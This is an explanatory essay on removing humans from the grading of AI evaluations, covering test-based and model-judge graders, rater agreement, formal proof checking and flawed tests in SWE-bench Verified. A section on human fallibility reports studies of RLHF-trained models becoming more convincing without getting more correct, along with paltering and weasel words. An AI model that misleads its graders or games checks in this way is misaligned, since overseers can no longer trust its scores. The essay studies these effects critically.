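# Removing humans from the grading of AI evaluations: what is gained and what is lost

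## What does it mean to take humans out of the grading loop?

An AI evaluation is a test for an AI system. Someone gives the system a set of tasks, collects the responses and turns them into a score. The score should show something people want to know, such as how well the system does mathematics, whether it can repair software, or how readily it helps with a dangerous request. Each response needs a verdict, such as pass or fail, before it can count toward the score. A person who knows the subject can give that verdict, but so can a fixed computer check or another AI model, in which case nobody has to look at the individual responses.

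Taking humans out of the grading loop is usually called automated evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, defines it as scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". This excludes only direct judgement of individual items. People still make many judgements in an automated evaluation, most of them before the first response arrives.

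### From a question to a score

Suppose a small team maintains an open-source invoicing program. A user once reported that the program crashed when exporting the customer list to a spreadsheet if one of the customers had no name. The team fixed the bug and added two automatic tests with the fix. One test exports a list that includes a nameless customer and checks that the program does not crash. The other exports three ordinary customers and compares the file, character by character, with a stored copy.

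An evaluator now gives an AI system the bug report and the old, broken code, and asks for a fix. The system returns a patch (a set of changes to the code). Whether the patch counts as a success depends on a chain of decisions.

| Step | In the bug-fix example | Who does it when grading is automated |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to measure | Skill at repairing reported faults in real software | People |
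| Write the tasks | The bug report and the old code | People, sometimes with a model's help |
| Fix the answer key | The two tests and the stored file | People, usually |
| Write the grading rule | A patch passes if it passes both tests | People |
| Apply the rule to each response | Run the tests on the patch | A machine |
| Settle disputes | Look again at a verdict that seems odd | A machine, or nobody |
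| Add up | Compute the share of patches that pass | A machine, with a formula people chose |
| Interpret | Claim that the system "can fix 60% of bugs" | People |

The evaluation instrument consists of the tasks, the answer key (the recorded standard for a right response), the grading rule and the method for adding up the results. The grading loop is the part of the evaluation that repeats for every response: comparing it with the standard, giving a verdict and settling any doubts. Other writers divide the process into fewer parts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) has four: a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the recorded one. *Towards Best Practices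 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice published in early 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, has three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, then analysing and reporting the results. In all of these divisions, the grading loop is a small part in the middle of the process.

So an evaluator who "removes the humans" usually removes them from two of the eight steps, applying the rule and settling disputes. The dispute step tends to disappear altogether. A developer who thinks a maintainer has misread a patch can argue with the maintainer, but when two tests grade the patch, their result stands until someone thinks to audit it. If the graders are AI models, the evaluator can at least have several of them vote.

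An automated grader still applies judgements that people made earlier. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects, grades an AI system's patch by running test code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, points out in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* that the original human developers wrote those tests when they fixed the problems themselves. OpenAI notes in an analysis of coding evaluations that such tests can be too strict, because the developers wanted to check one specific change and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

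Grading without people is not new either. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, 17.1% used language models as graders, and 13.0% used people. Only 1.8% relied on human ratings alone. The share using language models has probably risen since then, given that the Network's 2026 guidance describes automatic grading as often done by a language model. Language models are also used in earlier steps, and 31.2% of the benchmarks in the review included task material that a language model had generated.

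### What takes the grader's place

Three quite different things can stand in for the human grader, and they differ in how much somebody must write down beforehand.

A mechanical grader is a fixed procedure that needs no judgement to apply, such as exact matching, software tests or a program that checks mathematical proofs. It needs the most preparation, because someone has to foresee what a right response looks like and put that into a form a computer can check. In return, the same patch on the same machine gets the same verdict every time, apart from the occasional test that depends on the clock or the network. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists "reproducible" among the strengths of such graders but describes them as brittle when a valid response departs from the expected pattern.

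A model judge is a language model that grades the output of an AI system. It can work from an answer key, typically a reference answer that it compares with the response, or from a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points attached. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, list the judge's inputs as the item to grade, the criteria and an optional reference. Someone must still write the key or rubric, but it can be less exact than a test because the judge can recognise a right answer that is worded differently.

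Without an answer key or a rubric, the judge has only the task, the response and an instruction such as "decide whether this is a good fix". This takes almost no preparation, but the standard is unwritten and comes from whatever the model absorbed in training. If the judge and the tested system learned the same habits, the grading can become circular, and scores can rise without any improvement in quality. In practice, the difference between judging with and without a rubric is smaller than it looks, because language models often follow their own reading of a criterion even when the prompt defines it, according to earlier work cited by Chehbouni and colleagues.

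Whether a model judge repeats its verdict depends partly on its temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites repeat tests in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature one. Consistency also depends on the task. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most self-consistent judge on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation questions, reached the same judgement in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases, while judges were more consistent on two sets of summaries. The Network's guidance warns that a model's outputs can vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests on its servers. Anthropic warns that a vague rubric also produces inconsistent judgements.

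### One patch and four graders

The AI system's patch catches the error that a missing name causes, skips that customer, and carries on with the next, so the invoicing program no longer crashes.

The maintainer tries the patch on her own list of 212 customers, and the exported file has only 209. She fails the patch because it dropped three customers without warning, which is arguably worse than a crash, since the user would at least notice a crash.

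The patch passes both tests because the export finishes and the three ordinary customers come out exactly as in the stored file. Neither test counts the customers when one has no name.

The model judge with a rubric scores the patch out of ten: four points if the reported crash no longer occurs, two if the patch leaves unrelated code alone, two for readable code and two for a clear explanation. A patch needs at least seven points to pass. The judge takes off one point for a thin explanation and passes the patch with nine.

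The model judge without a rubric fails the patch, citing the lack of a new test, which the user hadn't requested. On a second run, it passes the same patch.

That makes two passes and two fails. The maintainer and the judge without a rubric agree on the first run, but only the maintainer found the fault. Counting how often two graders agree would not show that difference.

A false pass is a wrong or inadequate response that the grader accepts. The tests and the judge with the rubric have each produced one here. A false fail is a correct response that the grader rejects. Another patch could produce one by exporting the nameless customer with an empty cell for the name and putting quotation marks around every name in the file. The file format allows the quotation marks, and any spreadsheet opens the file just as before. The maintainer would accept this patch, but it fails the second test because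 the stored copy has no quotation marks.

Real benchmarks have the same problem. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical command-line work, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked only one location.

All this treats the maintainer's verdict as the truth, which we can stipulate in an invented example. Real maintainers' verdicts are less reliable. When METR showed current maintainers of three projects patches that human developers had written and the projects had already accepted, the maintainers accepted about 68% of them. The ground truth, meaning the facts about which responses are right, is separate from any grader's opinion, including a human expert's.

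### How a grader can be reliable and wrong

Reliability is how far repeated grading of the same response gives the same verdict. Validity is how far the score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Run the two tests on the customer-skipping patch a thousand times and they will return a thousand passes, every one of them false. On that patch the tests are perfectly reliable, and as a measure of whether the customer list survives the export they are invalid. (A grader that passed every patch unread would be perfectly reliable too.)

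Chehbouni and colleagues connect the two terms to two kinds of error. Random error, which changes from one run to the next, is a matter of reliability. Systematic error, which pushes the same way each time, is a matter of validity. For a judge that gives points, one can write a single score as

score = q + b + e

where q is the quality the response really has, b is the judge's bias and e is chance. Average the scores from k runs and, if the chance errors are independent, their typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The bias b stays exactly where it was. More runs give a steadier number, and if b is large it is a steadier wrong number.

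*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score essays, found roughly this pattern. Nine of twelve judges met a customary standard for reliability after reading each essay once, and the other three needed two readings. Changing the temperature changed the spread of a judge's scores but barely affected its average severity. But the audit's benchmark for accuracy was the typical gap between two trained human raters, and the best judge beat it on only one of four sets of essays. The audit says that "replication sharpens a biased estimate", meaning that repeated readings make a judge's scores more consistent without correcting its bias.

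Reliability still gets a lot of attention because an evaluator can measure it just by running the grader again. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) has each judge grade every response three times with the same rubric and counts how often all three scores are identical. That count uses no human ratings, and the study reports agreement with people separately. Validity needs an outside standard, and the *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledge that often the best researchers can do is argue for validity conceptually.

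Calling a judge "reliable" can mean several things. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes four problems: run-to-run instability, systematic biases (such as preferring whichever answer comes first), sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, and disagreement between judges. Here, reliability means only run-to-run stability, so a judge that always prefers the first answer counts as reliable despite its bias.

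Validity also depends on what people claim on the basis of a score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) contrasts two accounts of validity, one that locates it in the instrument and one that locates it in the interpretation of the score. The invoicing tests support the interpretation account, because the same pass justifies the claim that a patch lets the export finish when a name is missing, but not the claim that the patch is ready to use. When METR's human reviewers judged whether a patch was ready to merge into a real project, they looked at core functionality, test coverage, documentation, formatting and general code quality. Test code mostly checks core functionality. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats this as a question about content, asking whether the evaluation covers the full scope of the thing or only a part that is easy to measure.

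### Two questions to ask of any verdict

Is the verdict right by the instrument's own rule? And does the rule measure what matters?

The machine correctly applied the rule to pass any patch that passes both tests, but that rule didn't cover lost customers, so the customer-skipping patch passed. The judge with the rubric also followed its rule, which had the same gap. If it had deducted six points for a spelling mistake that wasn't there, it would have misapplied the rubric, and a second judge or a human checking against the rubric could have caught the error. The judge with no key and no rubric had no written rule to check its verdict against, so we can only ask whether its verdicts favor good software.

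In a case from Anthropic's guide, the two answers differ in the other direction. The company's model Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking in a benchmark of customer-service tasks. It found a loophole in the airline's policy and, by Anthropic's account, got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen. It failed the task as written because the grader correctly applied a rule that was wrong about what a good result looked like.

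In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) divide the question about the rule further, into two. People can dispute the concept, such as whether "fixing the bug" includes leaving readable code behind. Or they can accept the concept and dispute how the instrument measures it, such as whether these two tests would detect a missing customer. Wallach and colleagues want to keep these disputes separate partly because different people can contribute to each. For example, an accountant who uses the invoicing program can say what a correct customer list is without being able to read test code.

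Automation mostly affects the first of the two questions, by making a rule cheap and consistent to apply. It can harm the answer to the second. The Network's guidance warns that the decision to automate pulls evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, and it asks them to make that decision an explicit step in the design. The invoicing team's two tests already apply their rule without error, but somebody has to think of counting the customers to get a better rule.

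## How reliable are human graders, and what is gained without them?

Evaluators usually judge an automated grader by comparing it with people, so it matters how reliable human graders are. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the code their own projects had already accepted. The projects' standards may have risen, or two competent people may often reach different verdicts on the same patch. Researchers usually measure how consistent graders are by giving several of them the same responses and counting how often they agree.

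### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two people grade the same 100 answers. They agree on 85, passing 75 and failing 10. Of the remaining 15, the first grader passes 5 and the second passes the other 10.

But both of them pass most of what they see, and two people who do that will often agree even if neither reads the answers. The first passes 80% and the second 85%. If they handed out verdicts at random at those rates, they would both pass 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the answers and both fail 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%, so they would agree on 71%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen published in 1960, measures how much of the remaining room the graders filled:

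κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. Our two graders achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", but they based the boundaries on personal opinion. Kappa also depends on the mix of passes and fails. If the graders had both passed 42 answers, both failed 43, and disagreed on the other 15 (one passing 7 of them, the other passing the remaining 8), they would again have agreed on 85%, but kappa would be 0.70. So a kappa from a benchmark where nearly everything passes is hard to compare with one where half the answers fail.

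Kappa doesn't show which grader is right, either. If every answer is either right or wrong, one of the two graders is mistaken about each of the 15 disputed answers, so they made at least 15 errors between them. They may have made many more, because two graders who overlook the same fault will both pass a wrong answer.

### How many raters does an item need?

An evaluator who worries about relying on one person's verdict can ask more people, called raters, to grade each item. Since money is limited, more raters per item means fewer items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examines how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item.

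The study used a simulator because real datasets rarely have enough ratings per item to try out every combination. The simulator starts from a statistical distribution fitted to a real dataset. It draws ratings from a simulated pool of people to serve as reference answers, then draws responses from two simulated AI models. Model A's responses follow the same distribution as the people's ratings. Model B's start from that distribution too, but the simulator disturbs them by a set amount, so A is better by construction. The simulation tests whether an evaluation with N items and K ratings per item would detect that difference.

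To decide whether an evaluation reliably tells two models apart, the simulator scores both against the human ratings and compares the gap between their scores with the gaps that appear when it mixes their responses at random. If a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, the evaluation has reliably told the models apart. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports simulations with 100 to 50,000 total ratings and 1 to 500 raters per item.

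All five datasets involve some judgement. The Toxicity dataset has 107,620 social media comments labelled by 17,280 people. DICES has 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety, and D3code has 4,554 items that 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness. The other two contain answers to different questions about the same 2,000 job-related tweets, each with five raters.

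The best split depended mostly on the measure. One measure, accuracy, checks whether the model matches the most common human label for each item. Another, total variation, compares how often humans and the model give each label. If six of ten raters call a comment toxic and the model calls it toxic nine times out of ten, this counts as a match for accuracy, but the total variation is 0.3. The table gives the smallest budget that reliably separated the two models at one level of disturbance, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

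| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings (raters per item) | Total variation: total ratings (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| D3code | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

One or two raters per item were best for accuracy in four of the five datasets. The fifth has twelve possible labels, so a handful of raters will often fail to produce a clear winner. For total variation, the best number of raters per item was never below 40.

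Evaluations commonly use three to five raters per item, which can be a poor compromise. In simulations with 2,500 ratings on the Toxicity data, Pandita and colleagues found that the better model beat the worse one on accuracy in 86% of runs with one rater per comment, but in only 70% with five and 23% with 250. More raters make the majority label steadier for both models, so the worse one catches up, and they leave fewer comments on which to compare the two. On total variation, the better model won in 86% of runs with one rater, 78% with five, and 87% with 250. Five raters therefore did worse than one on both measures. With the same number of ratings, they cover only a fifth as many comments and still don't show the spread of opinion on any of them.

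Korn and Welty conclude that evaluators often need more than ten raters per item. That holds if the evaluator cares about the range of human opinion, but not in general, because a single rater does well in the accuracy column. A companion paper, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), reports from seven datasets that, for the same budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible comparisons than collecting fewer.

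I would be wary of copying the numbers in the right-hand column, though, because 1,000 ratings at 120 per item cover only eight comments. That may be enough to detect a model whose errors are spread evenly, which is roughly how the simulator makes model B worse. But a real model might handle most comments well and fail on sarcasm, and a sample of eight could easily contain no sarcastic comments. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried other kinds of error or checked the results against newly collected ratings.

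The simulator also treats ratings of different items as unrelated, when in practice one person rates many items and brings the same habits, such as strictness, to all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fitted distributions with repeated draws from the real ratings, which made it possible to keep each person's ratings together. In the Toxicity data, the same raters had labelled comments in batches of 20. Separating the models on accuracy took 500 ratings when the analysis ignored these batches and 2,500 when it accounted for them. Most public datasets don't record which rater gave which label, so nobody can make this correction for them.

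How more raters help depends on the question. Whether a joke is offensive may have no single right answer, in which case the raters' disagreement is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. But the patch in the invoicing example skips three customers, so a reviewer who passes it is wrong no matter how many colleagues also pass it.

### Fatigue, drift and persuasion

Extra raters cancel out errors that differ from person to person. They do much less about errors that people share.

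Some errors in human grading arise within a single working day. Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014) had 72 raters score recordings from a spoken English test in shifts of different lengths, and the shorter shifts generally produced better scoring. Graders' standards can also drift over days or weeks without anyone deciding to change them. Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed 16 trained raters who marked the writing of more than 8,000 schoolchildren over seven days. Ten were significantly harsher or more lenient on the last day than on the first.

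Both studies are about school and language tests, but people who evaluate AI models have the same problem. If a panel grades last year's model in March and this year's in June, they can't tell a better model from a more lenient panel. Mixing the old and new responses without labels and grading them together would prevent this, but they would have to keep the old responses and pay to have them graded again.

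Other errors come from how evaluators choose and train graders. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) lists poor attention and the use of crowd workers who lack the background for specialised tasks. It recommends adding questions that only an attentive person gets right, and testing graders on items with known answers. Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, describes evidence that even trained markers use rules of thumb and an internal sense of what a good answer looks like, as well as the written criteria.

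Style also affects verdicts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) varied the assertiveness of AI-written text and found that it distorted how many factual errors people noticed. This matters most when an answer is slow to check, because its confidence is easier to see than its correctness.

An AI system might even learn to exploit this. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model so that its responses earn higher ratings from people, or from a second model trained to imitate people's ratings. A response can earn a higher rating by being better or by only looking better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which happens by giving people three to ten minutes to judge each response to questions about long texts and to programming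 problems, then comparing the verdicts with known answers. After RLHF, the model was more convincing but no better at the tasks. They reported that the rate at which people accepted wrong responses rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the code.

The paper became a standard reference for the idea that human graders can be fooled, but its evidence is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in its code. They argue that these bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still consider it clearly true that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

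*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports that more general point. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating of five, a 48% increase, but misleading language also became more common. On a set of politically sensitive prompts, weasel words rose by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%, with smaller rises in unverified claims and in paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). So a model can earn better ratings while writing less honestly. The paper doesn't measure how often a careful person would mark a wrong answer as right, and with the Wen result in doubt, this report has no good figure for it. I suspect the effect is real, and larger when graders are rushed or don't know the subject well.

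People can also trust a grader's draft too much. Slator, a translation-industry outlet, reports an experiment in which researchers planted false error marks for human raters to review. A minority of the raters left about 80% of the false marks in place.

### What a fixed procedure gives

Fatigue and confident explanations don't affect test code, so it avoids the errors above. Evaluators also have other reasons to remove people from grading. Williamson says that exam boards considering AI most often want to save time and money and rely less on experts, though some also hope for more consistent or fairer marking.

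Mechanical graders and model judges differ most clearly in consistency. Williamson compares four kinds of marking system. An older engine that scores measurable features of an essay gives the same essay the same mark every time, and so does a neural network trained on human-marked essays. The two kinds based on large language models do "not necessarily" do so. Repeatable marks make it easier to compare AI systems, because a two-point gap between two systems must then come from their responses.

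Both kinds of automated grader save time and money. Pandita and colleagues could not test their simulation on new human ratings because their lab couldn't afford to collect enough of them. If a verdict takes a person five minutes, 1,000 verdicts take about 83 hours, and grading the next version of the AI system takes another 83. With a mechanical grader, most of the work is done at the start, and each verdict then takes almost no time. If the tests take F hours to write and a person needs h hours per verdict, automation saves time after about F/h responses. With 40 hours of writing and five minutes per verdict, that is 480 responses. A model judge needs less preparation, but the evaluator pays for every call to the model.

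Speed matters apart from cost because developers want to know the same day whether a change made the system worse. Both kinds of automated grader can score many responses in parallel, so a team can evaluate every intermediate version of a model during training, which would be impractical with a panel of experts.

Removing human graders also makes larger evaluations affordable. With 100 independent tasks and a true pass rate of 60%, the score has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error falls to about 0.5. An evaluator who wants to detect a two-point improvement therefore needs thousands of tasks, and few can pay people to grade thousands of responses for every model. Adding tasks, like repeating runs, doesn't reduce bias.

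Outsiders can also check the result. If an evaluator publishes the responses, the tests and the software they run on, anyone can repeat the grading and should get the same verdicts. Nobody can do that with a human panel, because the same people might not be available, and if they were, they would have seen the answers before. If the judge is a model that its developer has released for download, an outsider can run the same version, although the verdicts may still vary. If the model is only available through a company's servers, the company can change or withdraw it, and then nobody can repeat the original grading.

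Mechanical grading also requires people to settle the rule in advance, because somebody has to write a test suite before it can run. The evaluator can still rewrite the tests after seeing the scores, unless something prevents it. A human grader who reads an unexpected answer has to decide on the spot whether it counts, perhaps after noticing which system is winning. With a model judge, the evaluator can fix the prompt in advance, but not how the model will interpret "a clear explanation" in a particular answer.

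Finally, a human grader may have a stake in the result. An employee grading her own company's model, or a contractor who hopes for more work from that company, has a reason to be generous. Automated graders have no jobs to protect, but the people who wrote the tests or the prompt may have the same reasons to be generous. With a mechanical grader, an outsider can look for such bias in the grading rule. A model judge may also favour certain responses because of its training, and reading the prompt won't reveal that.

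So both kinds of automated grader are cheaper and faster than humans and can grade more answers, but only the mechanical kind dependably gives the same result each time and follows a complete rule that outsiders can inspect. How much quality is lost in exchange depends on what the human grader was doing. Williamson points out that for a multiple-choice exam, experts use their judgement when writing the question and the mark scheme, and the marking itself needs none. For short answers, they can decide most of the doubtful cases beforehand, such as which synonyms count. But marking a long essay requires expert judgement. Even a human marker who takes shortcuts can fall back on reading and understanding the answer, which a mechanical grader cannot do.

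### The best case is a formal proof

Checking formal proofs gives nearly all of these benefits at once. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software for writing mathematics in a language precise enough for a computer to check. The author writes a statement and its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel rejects the proof if any step fails.

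The kernel checks only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether an AI system found it by guessing thousands of times or by a method nobody understands. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. The kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely, and independent programs can recheck the proof. An invalid proof could pass only because of an error in the kernel or a loophole around it. In Lean, for example, an author can put a placeholder where a step is missing or add their own axioms, so an evaluator must reject proofs that do either.

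A mathematician reading a forty-page argument may skip a step that looks routine, or trust a confident sentence when she is tired. The kernel checks routine steps as strictly as hard ones.

A formal statement may still not say what people meant by it. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Somebody might write it in Lean as "for every even natural number n above 2, there are primes p and q such that n − p − q = 0." In ordinary arithmetic this is the same claim, but in Lean it is weaker, because subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. For n = 100, the condition holds with p = 101 and q = 2, because 100 − 101 is 0 and 0 − 2 is 0. There is always a prime larger than n, so the statement has a very short proof. The kernel will correctly accept that proof, even though it doesn't prove Goldbach's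 conjecture.

An evaluator who uses this statement as a test item will record a false pass on one of the most famous problems in mathematics. To catch the error, a person who knows how Lean subtracts has to read the statement. Running the kernel again or using a second proof checker won't help.

Software has the same problem. A programmer could prove that the invoicing program never crashes during an export, and the proof would cover every possible customer list, which no set of tests can do. The program could still drop the nameless customers, because nobody asked for a proof that it keeps them. Formal checking still reduces the human work, since a person can check a short statement once and then let the machine grade any number of long proofs of it. But it can produce false fails if the task allows ordinary written proofs, because a correct proof won't pass unless someone translates it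 into the formal language.

### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists were comparing expert judgement with fixed rules long before anyone graded an AI system. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) looked at predictions such as whether a prisoner would break parole or how well a student would do at college. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the information and forms an opinion. Mechanical prediction uses a formula or a table, so anyone who applies it correctly to the same information gets the same forecast. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two, and in all but one, the mechanical method did about as well as the experts or better.

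*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) repeated the comparison across 136 studies. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%. The result held for both experienced and inexperienced judges.

Part of this argument carries over to mechanical grading. Experts may give two different forecasts when shown the same file twice. A formula removes this chance error because it always gives the same forecast for the same file, and a fixed rule should do the same for grading.

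Meehl and Grove could check the predictions of both the expert and the formula against what happened. A prisoner either broke parole or didn't, and neither the expert nor the formula influenced how the researchers recorded it. Graders often have no such outcome to check against. When they judge whether an explanation is clear or a patch is readable, the only available standard may be another person's opinion.

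Treating human verdicts as the truth can make a better grader look worse. Suppose an expert grades 90 out of 100 responses correctly, a mechanical grader gets 95 right, and they never make a mistake on the same response. They disagree on 15 responses, so an evaluator who checks the mechanical grader against the expert will report that it is 85% accurate, when it is actually 95% accurate. No grader can beat the expert under this method, because every disagreement counts as the other grader's error. Williamson warns that agreement with human marks is not enough to establish validity, and that it matters whether a system is supposed to copy human marking, flaws included, or improve on it.

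In many of those studies, researchers had also fitted the formulas to past cases with known outcomes, so information that had predicted well before got a large weight. Test suites usually lack this advantage. The invoicing team had no record of past outcomes to base its two tests on, and nobody had used past patches to set the points in the rubric.

Mechanical prediction sometimes still relied on experts. Meehl distinguished between gathering information and combining it, and in some studies the formula combined clinicians' ratings. The closest equivalent in AI evaluation is a rubric in which a person decides whether each criterion is met and a fixed formula adds up the points. So the psychological evidence supports using a fixed formula to combine judgments more strongly than it supports removing people from reading and judging the answers.

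Meehl also described a case where the expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and we learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so we should ignore its prediction. The three missing customers were likewise a decisive fact that the tests could not take into account. But experts who may overrule a formula whenever they like tend to find too many such exceptions, which brings the inconsistency back. The maintainer had a good reason to overrule the tests, because anyone could repeat her count of the customers.

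Some evaluators could collect the kind of outcome data that Meehl had. A team could record the test results and the maintainer's verdict for every patch. It could then set up a trial copy of the program that includes some patches that failed the tests and some that the maintainer rejected, and collect bug reports for six months. The reports would miss any fault that no user noticed, but they wouldn't depend on either grader's verdict.

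## How often is a mechanical verdict wrong?

The invoicing team's two tests gave one patch a false pass and would give another a false fail. A benchmark score averages hundreds of such verdicts, so the effect of these errors on the score depends on how common each kind is.

### From wrong verdicts to a wrong score

Let p be the share of a system's responses that are really right. Let a be the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts, and b the share of right responses that it rejects. The evaluator then sees the score

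q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of right ones. A system that is right 80% of the time then scores 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 66%, where the first term counts the right responses that the grader accepts and the second counts the wrong ones it accepts. A system that is right 60% of the time scores 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 52%. The measured gap between the two systems is 14 points, while the real gap is 20.

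The same formula is equivalent to q = a + p(1 − a − b). A system that gets everything wrong scores 10% here, a perfect one scores 80%, and every difference between two systems shrinks to 70% of its real size. An evaluator needs more than twice as many tasks to detect the smaller difference with the same confidence. Anyone who knew a and b could solve for p, but estimating a and b usually takes human labels.

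The tests make the same mistakes on every run, so repeating them doesn't correct the score. Adding more tasks makes the score more precise, but it still converges on 66% instead of 80%.

So far the tests have had the same error rates on both systems, which keeps the systems in the right order. Suppose that system A is right 70% of the time and writes code much like the original developers', so the tests reject only 10% of its correct patches. System B is right 80% of the time but solves problems in its own way, and the tests reject 30% of its correct patches. With a = 0.10 for both, A scores 66% and B scores 58%, so the worse system leads by eight points. A's style might even come from contamination, if it saw the original fixes in training.

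The formula also shows that bad tests become more noticeable as AI systems improve, because they cause a larger share of the recorded failures. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.20, a system that is right 30% of the time is marked wrong on 69% of the tasks, and about 9% of those verdicts are mistaken. A system that is right 95% of the time is marked wrong on 23.5% of the tasks, and 81% of those verdicts are mistaken.

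### The tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was screened more carefully than most benchmarks. Its parent, SWE-bench, takes its bug reports and tests from 12 Python projects. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and others check that nothing else has broken. The AI system never sees the tests, and its patch must pass them all. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Veritas* that 93 developers screened 1,699 of these tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from those left after the screening.

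OpenAI went back to SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 because progress had slowed and flaws in the benchmark might have explained the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The audit found serious problems in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In about 49, the tests required details of one implementation. In about 26, they checked for things the task description didn't specify. The other seven had assorted problems.

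One of the 49 concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. According to the bug report, the diagrams should show type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original developer added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. That name isn't in the report, so a patch that draws the diagrams correctly but has no function with that name fails before any test runs. In another task, the original change fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, and the tests check all three although the task description covers only one.

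The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole set, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the tasks. The tests for those 362 must accept o3's usual solution, but they may still reject a different correct patch or accept a wrong one. The 16.4% counts tasks whose tests can reject a correct patch. It isn't an estimate of b, because an AI system that happens to make the same choices as the original developer will still pass such a task.

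METR's study with project maintainers found only one false fail in 27 issues, or about 4%. OpenAI had chosen tasks that a strong model kept failing, where false fails are most common, while METR's issues came from the few projects whose maintainers took part. METR also counted good patches that were actually rejected, whereas OpenAI counted tests that could reject good patches. The two results may not even conflict, since a standard 95% confidence interval for one case in 27 runs from about 1% to 18%.

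*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives a higher estimate for the whole set. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%, as overspecified, meaning that their tests demand something the description leaves open. Two language models from different companies were given each task's description and tests and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and a task was flagged if both answered no. On tasks that earlier evidence had sorted into good and bad, this method caught 89% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones.

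One flagged task is to stop a date-entry form from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0". A patch that stops the crash by returning what the user typed, as the form already does with other invalid dates, fails the test.

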